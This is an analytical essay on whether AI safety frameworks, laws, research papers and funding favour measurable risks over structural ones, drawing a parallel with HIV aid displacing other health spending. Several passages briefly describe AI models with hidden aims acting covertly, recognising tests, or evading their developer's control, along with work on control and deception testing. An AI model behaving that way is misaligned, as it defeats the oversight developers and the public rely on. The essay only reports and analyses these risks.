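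The same version removed persuasion from the list, so a model's skill at persuasion would no longer trigger the framework's safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The 2025 version tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI planned to address persuasion through rules on how its models behave, limits on their use in political campaigns and investigations of influence operations.

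Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to substantially change others' beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Two leading companies had reached opposite conclusions about closely related risks, so whether a framework includes a risk evidently depends on what the company thinks it can test and whether another of its policies could address the risk, not just on the risk itself.

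Anthropic's experience shows how hard manipulation is to test. The company has a separate framework for meeting its legal obligations, which includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. In September 2026, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safety training ran a simulated influence campaign and scored within the range for that threshold. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and because the people the model tried to influence were simulated. In biology, Anthropic had resolved its doubts about whether the model had reached the CB-1 threshold by assuming that it had. The card's summary includes no such assumption for manipulation.

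Anthropic's framework also covers risks that are much harder to measure than biological weapons. One threshold concerns a model that people rely on heavily and that has some ability to hide what it is doing, so it could secretly make a later catastrophe more likely. This is close to the case of a model with hidden aims, which testers may be unable to detect. Anthropic assesses this risk with a long chain of argument as well as tests. Judging by its contents, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other claims, that its models are unlikely to be very good at covert action and that severe hidden problems are unlikely given how it trained them. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain.

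So a company can list a risk without having a good test for it. A single model could cause a catastrophe through either hidden aims or bioweapons. This fits the earlier distinction between measurement and diffuseness, and suggests that diffuseness may be the bigger obstacle to listing a risk, at least at Anthropic. OpenAI required harms to be measurable, so both obstacles applied there.

Another of Anthropic's thresholds addresses a structural risk. It concerns AI that greatly speeds up research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself, and the stated reasons for it include rapid disruption to the global balance of power. To judge whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed this threshold, Anthropic asked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own progress, and whether the model could nearly replace its researchers. It answered no to both. Mowshowitz disputes the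 same verdict on Mythos 5.2, citing an estimate by the research group METR that AI is accelerating research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3 times. Because that range includes a doubling, the verdict depends heavily on which estimate one trusts and on what counts as "sustained". Anthropic can use numbers to assess this structural risk, but they measure the speed of research and not its effect on the balance of power.

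Lists also change when models approach a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It also cited a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level, which requires stronger safeguards. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each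 step.

A company framework is a weak guarantee if the company can rewrite it, even when the changes improve it. Bengio and colleagues note that many of the measures are voluntary and that companies have an uneven record of keeping earlier voluntary commitments. In one study they cite, companies did best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. Bengio and colleagues also found no clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable or for linking a model's abilities to real-world harm. These weaknesses affect the risks already listed, even without adding ones that are harder to measure.

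### What the laws count as harm

Laws can make parts of a framework compulsory. Anthropic uses its second framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53 and the code define the risks very differently.

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or acting in a way that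 would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The words "single incident" generally exclude diffuse risks. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate deaths over a year, the total would exceed the threshold of 50, but no single incident would. Discrimination, job loss and the erosion of democratic influence fit the definition even less well. Other laws may cover some of these harms, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to address them in their frameworks.

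New York's RAISE Act has a similar scope. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through such weapons or through a model's largely autonomous criminal conduct. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a comparable law, SB 315, in 2026.

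The European Union starts from a much broader idea. Its AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the European market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. It names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

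- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include risks to privacy, economic security and democratic processes, as well as the concentration of power, so it does cover some diffuse or structural risks. But it treats them less strictly than the four named risks. A developer must always assess a model for cyberattack risk, whereas it must assess concentration of power in the same way only if it first concludes that its model poses a systemic risk of that kind. It could easily fail to identify a hard-to-measure risk at that first step.

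### Rules that could serve any risk

Some legal duties could in principle help with any risk, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside audits. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours. Whistleblower protection could help because an employee may notice a problem that nobody has designed a test for. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028.

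Legal duties are often narrower than their names suggest. The reporting rule in California's SB 53 mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer counts only if the deception makes a catastrophe more likely. The law's whistleblower protection covers employees who report violations of it or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who thought the company's chatbot was slowly making voters more dependent on it would probably not be protected by SB 53, though other employment laws might help. Europe's rules are broader, because a "serious incident" under the AI Act can include a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights.

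Still, broadening a definition is easier than building a new reporting system. If California's legislators later wanted to cover a slower harm, they could add it to the incidents that developers already have to report. An audit might work better for a harm that produces no single incident, because an auditor can examine a year of a company's conduct, provided that the law specifies what to look for.

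Reports also have to reach the people who assess risk. Bengio and colleagues cite research finding that even leading companies with formal frameworks often lack a system for linking real incidents to their safety documents. They also describe a study of 20 organisations in an international reporting scheme. Most combined measurements with expert judgement, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their safeguards worked in the real world.

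### What government institutes are supposed to study

Government institutes could, in theory, cover the risks that companies leave out. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department also asked the centre to assess foreign AI systems and look for hidden flaws in them. The focus on "demonstrable" risks favours legible ones as plainly as OpenAI's condition that harms be measurable, and it gives the centre's staff little reason to study a risk whose existence is still in dispute.

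Britain made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This remit seems almost as narrow as the American one.

The British institute's research agenda, published three months later, was considerably broader. It listed cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, autonomous systems, "societal resilience" and "human influence". "Human influence" covers persuasion and manipulation by AI and people's emotional dependence on it, which is close to the risk that OpenAI had removed from its list the month before. A change of name and a ministerial announcement may therefore be a poor guide to what an institute's researchers study.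 A list of topics is not much better, because it doesn't show how many people work on each.

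## Where do the money and researchers in AI safety go?

The apparent split of AI safety effort depends on whether one counts papers, grants, public budgets or staff, and each count has large gaps. Still, most of the papers and several of the largest known grants concern understanding AI models or getting them to behave as intended. Tests for dangerous capabilities account for a small share of the papers and perhaps a sixth of the technical staff. Work on structural risks is hard to find in any of the counts.

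### Most safety research is neither testing nor structural

Most AI safety research falls outside both dangerous-capability testing and work on structural risks. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to find out why it behaves as it does, and alignment researchers try to get models to act as people intend. Both might help with a model that hides its aims, but neither would do much about job loss. Anyone who counts AI safety work using only those two categories must put this research in one of them, and that choice largely determines the result.

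How much AI safety research counts as "measurable work" depends heavily on the definition. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract, counting as safety only research on highly capable AI systems and severe risks such as misuse or loss of control. Of the 2,182 safety papers it found, 94% would count as measurable work if the term covers anything that relies on automated measurements, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Only 11 papers, or 0.5%, would count if it covers only papers mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities. That is fewer than the 21 papers on policy and governance, and far fewer than the 761 on interpretability, 422 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 398 on alignment training.

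The preference for measurement extends well beyond dangerous capabilities. A researcher with a new interpretability method also wants a number to show that it works. If measurable work is crowding out structural work, most of the competition, at least in conference papers, comes from technical research on models rather than bioweapons tests.

Another count in 2026 covered three of the same conferences and included some of that year's papers. Of its 2,328 safety papers, 55 were on dangerous-capability tests and 26 were on policy and governance. The other count had more papers on policy and governance than on dangerous-capability tests, but both topics were a tiny share of safety papers in each count. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both counts used language models from the same family and only the papers' titles and abstracts.

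Conference papers are a poor measure of capability testing. Outside experts did a good deal of work on Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, but the company published the results in a system card rather than a conference paper. Government institutes can also test a model without writing a conference paper. The true share of effort that goes into testing is therefore probably well above 0.5%, though we can't estimate how far above from conference papers.

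### What companies publish

Company research deserves a separate look because companies run many of the capability tests themselves. In an early count, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
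| Interpretability | 19 |
| Making models reliable on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| All other topics | 11 |

Delaney and colleagues counted only technical research on developing safe AI, so their count couldn't have included work on structural risks. They left out research on the settings in which AI operates and on risks from systems already in use.

Delaney and colleagues also considered why companies choose some topics over others. Training on human feedback, for instance, also improves the product. They expected companies to keep neglecting three topics: deliberately building small models that misbehave so that researchers can study them, studying interactions between AI systems, and designing systems that are safe from the start. All three are technical, and the first is quite easy to experiment on. This suggests that companies can neglect a topic because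 it does little for their products, even when researchers can measure it.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, cast a wider net. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. A keyword search and then a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The language model put each of these into one of eight categories:

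- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- interpretability and transparency
- ethics and bias
- privacy and security
- policy and governance
- safety of AI agents
- risks after deployment

Companies published sharply more papers on alignment and on testing over the period. Their interest in ethics and bias faded, leaving the subject mostly to universities, while policy and the risks of deployed products were low priorities throughout. This is probably the best published support for the critics' complaint about company research, but the "testing and evaluation" category includes ordinary performance benchmarks and checks that a model still answers correctly after small changes to a question, so its growth may have little to do with dangerous capabilities.

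Strauss and colleagues also searched for keywords on eight neglected topics, including medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright and behaviour such as flattery or persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned any of them. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, most of which were not about safety, so they don't measure the share of safety research that covers these topics. The keywords also included nothing on job loss or the concentration of power, so the low figures are a reason to worry about harm from AI products but provide little evidence about structural risks.

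Companies may also be publishing less of their work. Strauss and colleagues saw signs of a general decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. Commercial secrecy may be one reason. If companies are more secretive about some topics than others, published papers will give a distorted picture of what their researchers do.

### What the funders pay for

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown very fast. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of the money it distributes comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

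Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from an online platform for grants, estimates AI safety giving by 13 funders. Its November edition gives these figures for the six largest:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main interests in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Technical safety, security, policy, training researchers |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, young people |
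| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Advice to wealthy donors, and its own funds |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Misuse, welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Safety and governance in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Extinction risk, limits on AI, good uses of AI |

The 13 estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, but this counts some money twice because some funders give to others. Totals for a single funder also vary with what is counted. Manifund's figure for Coefficient in 2025 is $58 million higher than Coefficient's own, because Manifund added up all the published grants from two funds while Coefficient counted three kinds of work. Coefficient's public database also omits some very large grants.

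These totals don't separate capability testing, alignment and structural work, but the large grants that Coefficient describes give a hint of the split. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to cause harm. The research group Epoch AI is due to receive $68 million over three years, and an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety is getting an initial $10 million. About three quarters of this money is for alignment and control, and none of the four organisations exists mainly to test for dangerous capabilities. But Coefficient chose these grants to show how it is expanding, so the rest of its spending may look different.

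Epoch AI's grant would be hard to classify under any system, because the group measures how capable AI models are in general and is adding research on the economics of AI, which could help people understand a structural risk. Coefficient Giving's own categories don't solve this problem. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) divides Coefficient's work into visibility, safeguards and capacity. "Visibility" includes both tests for dangerous capabilities (Cybench for cyberattacks and LAB-Bench for biology) and data on which countries make computer chips.

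Biosecurity spending is also hard to classify. Coefficient reports its biosecurity grants separately, and they rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, puts biosecurity in its AI programme. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by the foundation's head of AI resilience, Zaremba, lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical treatments among the things it wants to support. These could save lives in a natural pandemic as well as in an attack with an AI-designed virus, and none involves testing an AI model. Counting spending on them as "work on measurable AI risks" could add hundreds of millions of dollars to that category over a few years.

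Zaremba wrote in June 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but it had not published a list of them by November, according to Manifund. A list might not show how much goes to independent testing and how much to basic research, since the foundation puts both, along with industry standards, under "AI model safety".

Some funders do name structural risks. The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. The fund covers the concentration of power and AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour, as well as weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, but it hasn't said how it will divide the money. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, $39 million of the $63 million went through tracks called "Freedom" and "Fairness".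 Those names suggest an interest in how AI affects power in society, but they aren't enough to classify the grants.

Other money for AI's effects on society doesn't appear in Manifund's AI safety table. Humanity AI (2026), a funding initiative, offered $10 million for community projects on education, work and culture. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits to explore how AI could improve local services, arts and journalism. Adding these sums would make spending on social questions look higher, but projects such as a theatre's experiments with AI are not research on the loss of citizens' influence.

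The omissions on the other side are larger. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports a commitment that includes AI tools, training and technical help for essential services in the United States. The commitment is about as large as Coefficient's expected spending on AI safety this year, although some of it is OpenAI's own products. It addresses a measurable risk, but it supports defence against cyberattacks rather than tests of whether a model can carry them out.

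### Public money

Public grants can be a misleading measure of public effort, as two government programmes show. The British institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for outside researchers, but not all of it is public money, since the backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability, control and reliability. Its current one-year awards are about $1.5 million each.

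These programmes mostly fund alignment, but they are an incomplete guide to government priorities because an institute's own employees do much of its capability testing, and their salaries come from its operating budget, not its grants. AI Forge also works with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so an institute with a narrow remit can still support research on hard-to-measure problems.

### Who does the work

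Staff numbers include people who publish nothing and receive no grants, but they are the roughest of the four measures. A September 2025 count, based on web searches and organisations' websites, estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The total in 2022 was 400. About 100 of the technical staff worked at organisations listed under evaluations: 50 at the British institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception.

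The figure of 100 is unreliable because each organisation has only one category in the count. All 40 of Anthropic's technical safety staff appear under interpretability, although the company also runs extensive capability tests. The British institute's 50 appear under evaluations, although the institute also studies persuasion and emotional dependence. The policy organisations have labels such as "governance" and "advocacy", which cover both work on bioweapons rules and work on the concentration of power.

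The estimates were also too low for some organisations and too high for others. A member of one Californian research centre said it had 18 technical staff, but the count listed 10. A researcher at a centre in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the risks of very advanced AI. The count missed the many academics who study AI safety but don't work for a safety organisation.

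The count is flawed, but it suggests that people are scarcer than money. Coefficient also says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its staff's time is the main limit on its impact. A shortage of people makes a positive k more likely in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

### A smaller share of a larger field

These figures are easy to misread because a count of "safety" research leaves out many researchers who study AI's effects on society but call their subject ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used keywords to sort 6,442 papers on the two subjects and found that 45% were purely about safety, 46% purely about ethics and the rest a mixture. Even with ethics included, structural risks are not a large topic. Of the 4,226 ethics papers that Silva and Oduro found, nearly two thirds were about fairness, discrimination,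 privacy or surveillance. Only 187 were about misinformation and public debate, and 58 about labour, including the work of preparing data for AI.

Between 2020 and 2025, the number of ethics papers accepted by the ten conferences almost quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, and ethics kept a steady 5% to 7% of all accepted papers. Its share of the combined ethics and safety total fell from 90% to 49% because safety research, which had only 34 papers in 2020, grew even faster. We can't tell from these figures how ethics would have fared without that growth in safety research.

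Even an actual decline in one kind of work would not prove that another kind displaced it. The companies that lost interest in ethics and bias while their work on alignment and testing grew may have moved researchers from one to the other. They may also have had a separate reason to stop working on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues point out that evidence that a product is biased can create legal trouble for the company that sells it.

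## Did money for one disease displace money for other health needs?

Donors record how much health aid they give and for what, so researchers can check claims of displacement against actual spending. In 2006, using figures up to 2003, Shiffman saw increasing evidence that HIV was crowding out other causes. HIV's share of health aid had more than tripled in five years, while funding for most other causes was stagnating. In Rwanda, where about 3% of people had HIV, three international programmes had allocated $187 million for HIV since 2003, while the government spent $37 million a year on health.

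Shiffman's longer analysis two years later made the picture less clear. The Center for Global Development's *Is Donor Spending on AIDS a "Gross Misallocation of Resources"?* (2008) summarises its main figures, which are in 2004 dollars and imply the following split:

| | 1992–93 | 2003–05 |
|---|---|---|
| All health aid | $2.7bn | $11.1bn |
| HIV/AIDS | about $0.1bn (5%) | about $3.3bn (30%) |
| Everything else | about $2.6bn (95%) | about $7.8bn (70%) |

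Aid for everything except HIV roughly tripled in value, although its share fell by a quarter. The exception to this growth was aid for population programmes, mainly family planning. The Center reports that this aid shrank after adjusting for inflation, but Lordan and colleagues say Shiffman's related work shows only that it may have stagnated.

The Center admits that nobody knows what donors would have given without the AIDS epidemic, so these totals can't show whether HIV funding displaced other aid.

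Even HIV's share of the total is uncertain. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* puts it at 23% or 47% in 2007, depending on the data source.

### American health aid

The United States gives more health aid than any other country, and most of the growth in that aid has gone to HIV. Carroll, Ruzgar and colleagues (2024), in *'Show me the money'*, sorted American health aid from 1995 to 2019 into money for specific diseases and money for health systems. The systems share fell from 42% in 1995 to 4% in 2007 and never rose above 12% afterwards. But total American health aid grew from $1.5 billion to $8.3 billion between 2000 and 2007, and the amount for health systems, a median of $615 million a year, showed no significant trend over the whole period.

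Systems funding did dip in dollar terms, since 4% of $8.3 billion is about $330 million, roughly half the 1995 amount. Most of the fall in share came in a single year, from 25% in 2006 to 4% in 2007, so officials may have changed how they classified some large projects. Shiffman put the American share for "health sector capacity" at just 1.1% in 2003, presumably because that category covers far fewer projects than Carroll and colleagues count as systems funding.

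HIV funding may not be the main reason aid for health systems stagnated. When Carroll and colleagues left HIV out, American aid for other specific diseases still rose significantly, while aid for health systems did not. American officials seem to have preferred disease programmes in general, so less money for HIV might have meant more for malaria or vaccines.

Reproductive health suffered a clearer loss. Its share of American health aid fell from 48% in 1995 to 2% in 2004. The dollar amount also fell, from about $720 million to at most $166 million, assuming total health aid in 2004 was no higher than the $8.3 billion of 2007. The share later recovered somewhat but never passed 20%. HIV funding is not the only possible cause, because American disputes over abortion have also affected money for family planning.

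For noncommunicable diseases, such as cancer and diabetes, there was hardly any money to displace. In 2019 the United States earmarked about $50,000 for them, while every other G7 country gave more than $5 million. The OECD database that Carroll and colleagues used had no category for these diseases before 2018, so it doesn't show what donors gave earlier. HIV funding might have kept new money away from them, but a study of past budgets couldn't detect that.

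### HIV money and malaria money

Lordan and colleagues looked beyond totals and compared 44 countries between 1991 and 2007 to see whether a country whose HIV aid rose unusually fast then received less for malaria, tuberculosis, its general health sector or anything else. Their regression controls for anything constant about a country, such as its climate, and anything that affected all countries in a given year, such as a worldwide rise in health aid. It also controls for national income and the previous year's funding, since donors often commit money for several years. It includes four measures of HIV aid, covering aid to the country itself and aid to all other countries, each for the current year and the year before.

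In the working-paper version, HIV aid displaced a small amount of health-sector aid. When HIV aid to a country was 1% higher, aid for its health sector was 0.09% lower in the same year. On that estimate, doubling HIV aid cuts health-sector aid by about 6%. For a country that received $20 million for each, doubling HIV aid would mean $20 million more for HIV and about $1.2 million less for its health sector.

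Lordan and colleagues found no statistically clear effect on aid for tuberculosis. They were unsurprised, because people with HIV are much more likely to develop active tuberculosis, which gives donors a reason to fund the two together. They also found no statistically clear effect on "other" health aid, but this category combines so many causes that gains in one could mask losses in another.

Lordan and colleagues' result for malaria was much larger. In the working paper, a 1% increase in HIV aid to a country was associated with about 10.6% less malaria aid there a year later. In the 29 countries with the most malaria, the decrease was 19%. The published article's abstract gives no figure but calls the malaria effect "large and worrying".

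The figure is too large to take literally. The regression uses logarithms, so the effect compounds. A 10% rise in HIV aid would cut malaria aid by 64%, and a doubling would cut a $10 million malaria programme to about $6,000. After the 28-fold rise in HIV funding, malaria aid should have almost vanished wherever HIV aid grew fastest, but it did not.

A labelling mistake might explain the figure. In the main results, the coefficient for the current year's HIV aid to the same country is always smaller than 0.1, while the one labelled as last year's is always larger than 1. It is odd for a one-year delay to make such a difference to every kind of aid. Large and erratic coefficients would be less surprising for HIV aid to all *other* countries. That total is almost identical for every country in a given year, and the regression has already removed whatever is common to the year, so very little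 variation remains to estimate an effect from.

If the labels on two rows of the table were swapped, the finding is instead that malaria aid to a country fell when HIV aid to other countries rose, and that the country's own HIV aid had almost no effect. Nobody seems to have tested this conjecture. Whether or not the labels were swapped, the malaria result is poor evidence of how much money HIV displaced.

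Lordan and colleagues may have been too quick to take some comfort from the results for countries where at most 1% of adults had HIV. All the displacement effects seemed to disappear there, but the malaria coefficient is still −4.7, which would mean that doubling HIV aid cut malaria aid by 96%. That estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so it can't establish that displacement was absent. The small loss of health-sector aid is the most believable result in the study.

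### What officials thought had happened

The statistics are shaky, and people's impressions can also mislead. *How countries cope with competing demands and expectations* reports on how people in several countries saw the setting of health priorities. Many of the people it quotes at national level believed that HIV had crowded out other priorities, but figures for health and HIV spending per person did not confirm this. Resentment was strongest in Burkina Faso, Ghana and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where HIV spending was lowest relative to health spending. That ratio was highest in Malawi.

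The complaints may still have had a basis. Many of the same people said earmarked money distorted their planning, and a manager who can't move HIV funds to a more urgent problem has reason to object even if the total budget has grown.

### When governments spend less of their own money

Aid can also displace the recipient's own spending, as in Uganda, where the finance ministry planned spending cuts to offset a Global Fund grant. Economists call aid "fungible" to the extent that this happens. An AI company would do the same if it cut its own budget for a line of research once a foundation started funding it.

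Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Public financing of health in developing countries*, estimated that for every dollar of health aid governments received, they moved between 43 cents and $1.14 of their own money from health to other priorities. The net effect of a dollar of aid on health spending therefore ranged from an increase of 57 cents to a decrease of 14 cents. When donors gave mainly to non-governmental organisations, governments' own health spending appeared to rise. Low-income countries doubled their own health spending over 12 years, to $18 billion in 2006, but the paper's claim is that it would have grown faster without the aid.

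David Roodman, who had written a popular program for the statistical method that Lu and colleagues used, doubted they had shown that aid caused governments to spend less on health. Governments that received more aid did spend less of their own money on health, but donors may have been giving more to countries whose governments spent little. Lu and colleagues had tried to rule this out with "instruments", variables that help predict aid but should have no separate connection to health spending. A standard test checks whether instruments are valid, but it becomes too easy to pass when there are too many. When Roodman obtained the data and code in 2012 and reduced the number of instruments, the test began to give bad results. In the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012), he concluded that the correlation may well be real but that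 its cause is uncertain. He also thought complete displacement implausible, because it would mean that PEPFAR had put no one on treatment.

The economist Nicolas Van de Sijpe found that aid spent outside a government's budget can also look like displacement. Suppose a donor spends $10 million through a health ministry and another $10 million building a hospital itself. If the government cuts nothing, health spending in the country rises by $20 million, but the ministry's accounts show only $10 million more. Anyone who compares those accounts with the donor's total will conclude that the government diverted half of the aid. Van de Sijpe's figures for a number of countries, described in CSAE's *Fungibility and off-budget aid*, suggest that such "off-budget" aid often makes up more than half of the total. In *The fungibility of health aid reconsidered* (2013), he reanalysed the data from Lu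 and colleagues with plausible assumptions about off-budget aid and found at most limited displacement.

Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon defended the original finding in *The fungibility of health aid*, where they argued that the data captured on-budget aid well enough. They added 23 countries and four years of data, used two methods that allow for the error Van de Sijpe described, and still found significant displacement. In another reply, *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013) gave the original estimate as 46 cents per dollar, with a plausible range of 24 to 67 cents.

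Displacement therefore seems likely to have been partial rather than complete. The 46-cent estimate deserves some caution, because its defenders belong to the same research group as several of the people who produced it. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, cite another team's estimate of 14 cents for low-income countries. They had earlier published a critique of Lu and colleagues but retracted it because of statistical errors. They maintain that the average hides large differences between countries, some of which raised their own health spending as aid increased.

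More recent work also points to partial displacement. According to *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, 1% more health aid through the public sector went with 0.026% less health spending from the government's own funds, both measured relative to the size of the economy. Aid that bypassed the government had no such effect. These are percentage changes, so they can't be compared directly with the 46 cents per dollar. The displacement per dollar depends on how much the government spends itself. If it spends $10 of its own for every dollar of aid, 1% more aid is one cent and 0.026% of $10 is about a quarter of a cent, so displacement is 26 cents per dollar. If it spends only as much as it receives, displacement is less than three cents per dollar.

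Governments may also respond differently when aid falls. *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure* (Dieleman and Hanlon, 2013) estimated that an extra dollar of aid reduced governments' own health spending by 62 cents, while losing a dollar had no statistically clear effect. If governments cut their spending when aid arrives but don't restore it when aid ends, a temporary grant could leave a country's health budget lower than before. But the uncertainty range for lost aid includes the possibility that governments replace two thirds of it.

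Sweeney, Suhrcke and Jeon (2018), in *The impact of SWAps on health aid displacement of domestic health expenditure*, found that sector-wide approaches (SWAps) may reduce displacement. Under these approaches, donors support a government's overall health plan rather than their own separate projects. One might expect more displacement as a result, because fewer donor conditions should make it easier for the government to withdraw its own money. The finding suggests that this kind of funding is not obviously easier to divert than money for a single disease.

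Displaced money is not necessarily wasted. Batniji and Bendavid point out that a government might spend it on a water treatment plant or on new cars for the cabinet. They cite a study of all kinds of aid, which found that money moved out of its intended sector did no worse for economic growth or infant survival than money that stayed. They add that state and local governments in the United States have diverted between 10 and 75 cents of each dollar they received from a higher level of government. Little is known about where poor countries' displaced health money went, because few governments publish a usable breakdown of spending by sector.

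## Did single-disease programmes weaken or strengthen other health services?

Much of the harm that critics of single-disease programmes feared would not appear in aid budgets. An HIV clinic can hire a district's only nurse without reducing the budget for children's health. Some benefits would not appear either, such as when the clinic gives the district its first working laboratory. Researchers have therefore also compared vaccinations, births and deaths in places with more and less HIV funding. Some found damage to other services, while others found benefits so large that HIV funding probably can't explain all of them.

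### Comparing one change with another

Many of these studies use difference-in-differences. *The impact of official development assistance for health on health outcomes* (Chagoma, Sweeney and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on health aid, summarises a well-known example on adult deaths in Africa between 2003 and 2008. In the countries where PEPFAR concentrated its efforts, deaths fell from 8.3 to 4.1 per 1,000 adults, a drop of 4.2. In other African countries they fell from 8.5 to 6.9, a drop of 1.6. The simplest estimate is the difference between the two drops, which suggests that PEPFAR prevented 2.6 deaths per 1,000 adults. The original study's full statistical model implied a smaller effect, with the odds of death about 14% lower.

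This subtraction gives PEPFAR's effect only if deaths would have fallen by the same amount in both sets of countries without the programme. Researchers can't observe whether this "parallel trends" assumption is true, so they check whether deaths in the two sets moved together before the programme began. The assumption is easier to believe here because both sets started from nearly the same death rate. But many of the adults PEPFAR saved had HIV, so the result doesn't settle whether other patients benefited. *Analysis of maternal and child health spillover effects in PEPFAR countries* (Gaumer, Crown and colleagues, 2023) found that deaths fell by more than HIV alone explained, but the excess was not statistically significant.

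### Evidence of harm

Grépin (2012), in *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery of different...*, studied sub-Saharan Africa from 2003 to 2010. She found that HIV aid had crowded out childhood immunisation in some countries, especially those with the fewest health workers per person, but may have improved some care for pregnant women, such as blood tests. A plausible explanation is that HIV programmes have to test pregnant women's blood to stop them passing the virus to their babies, which gives the programmes a reason to pay for testing staff and equipment but not for measles vaccinations.

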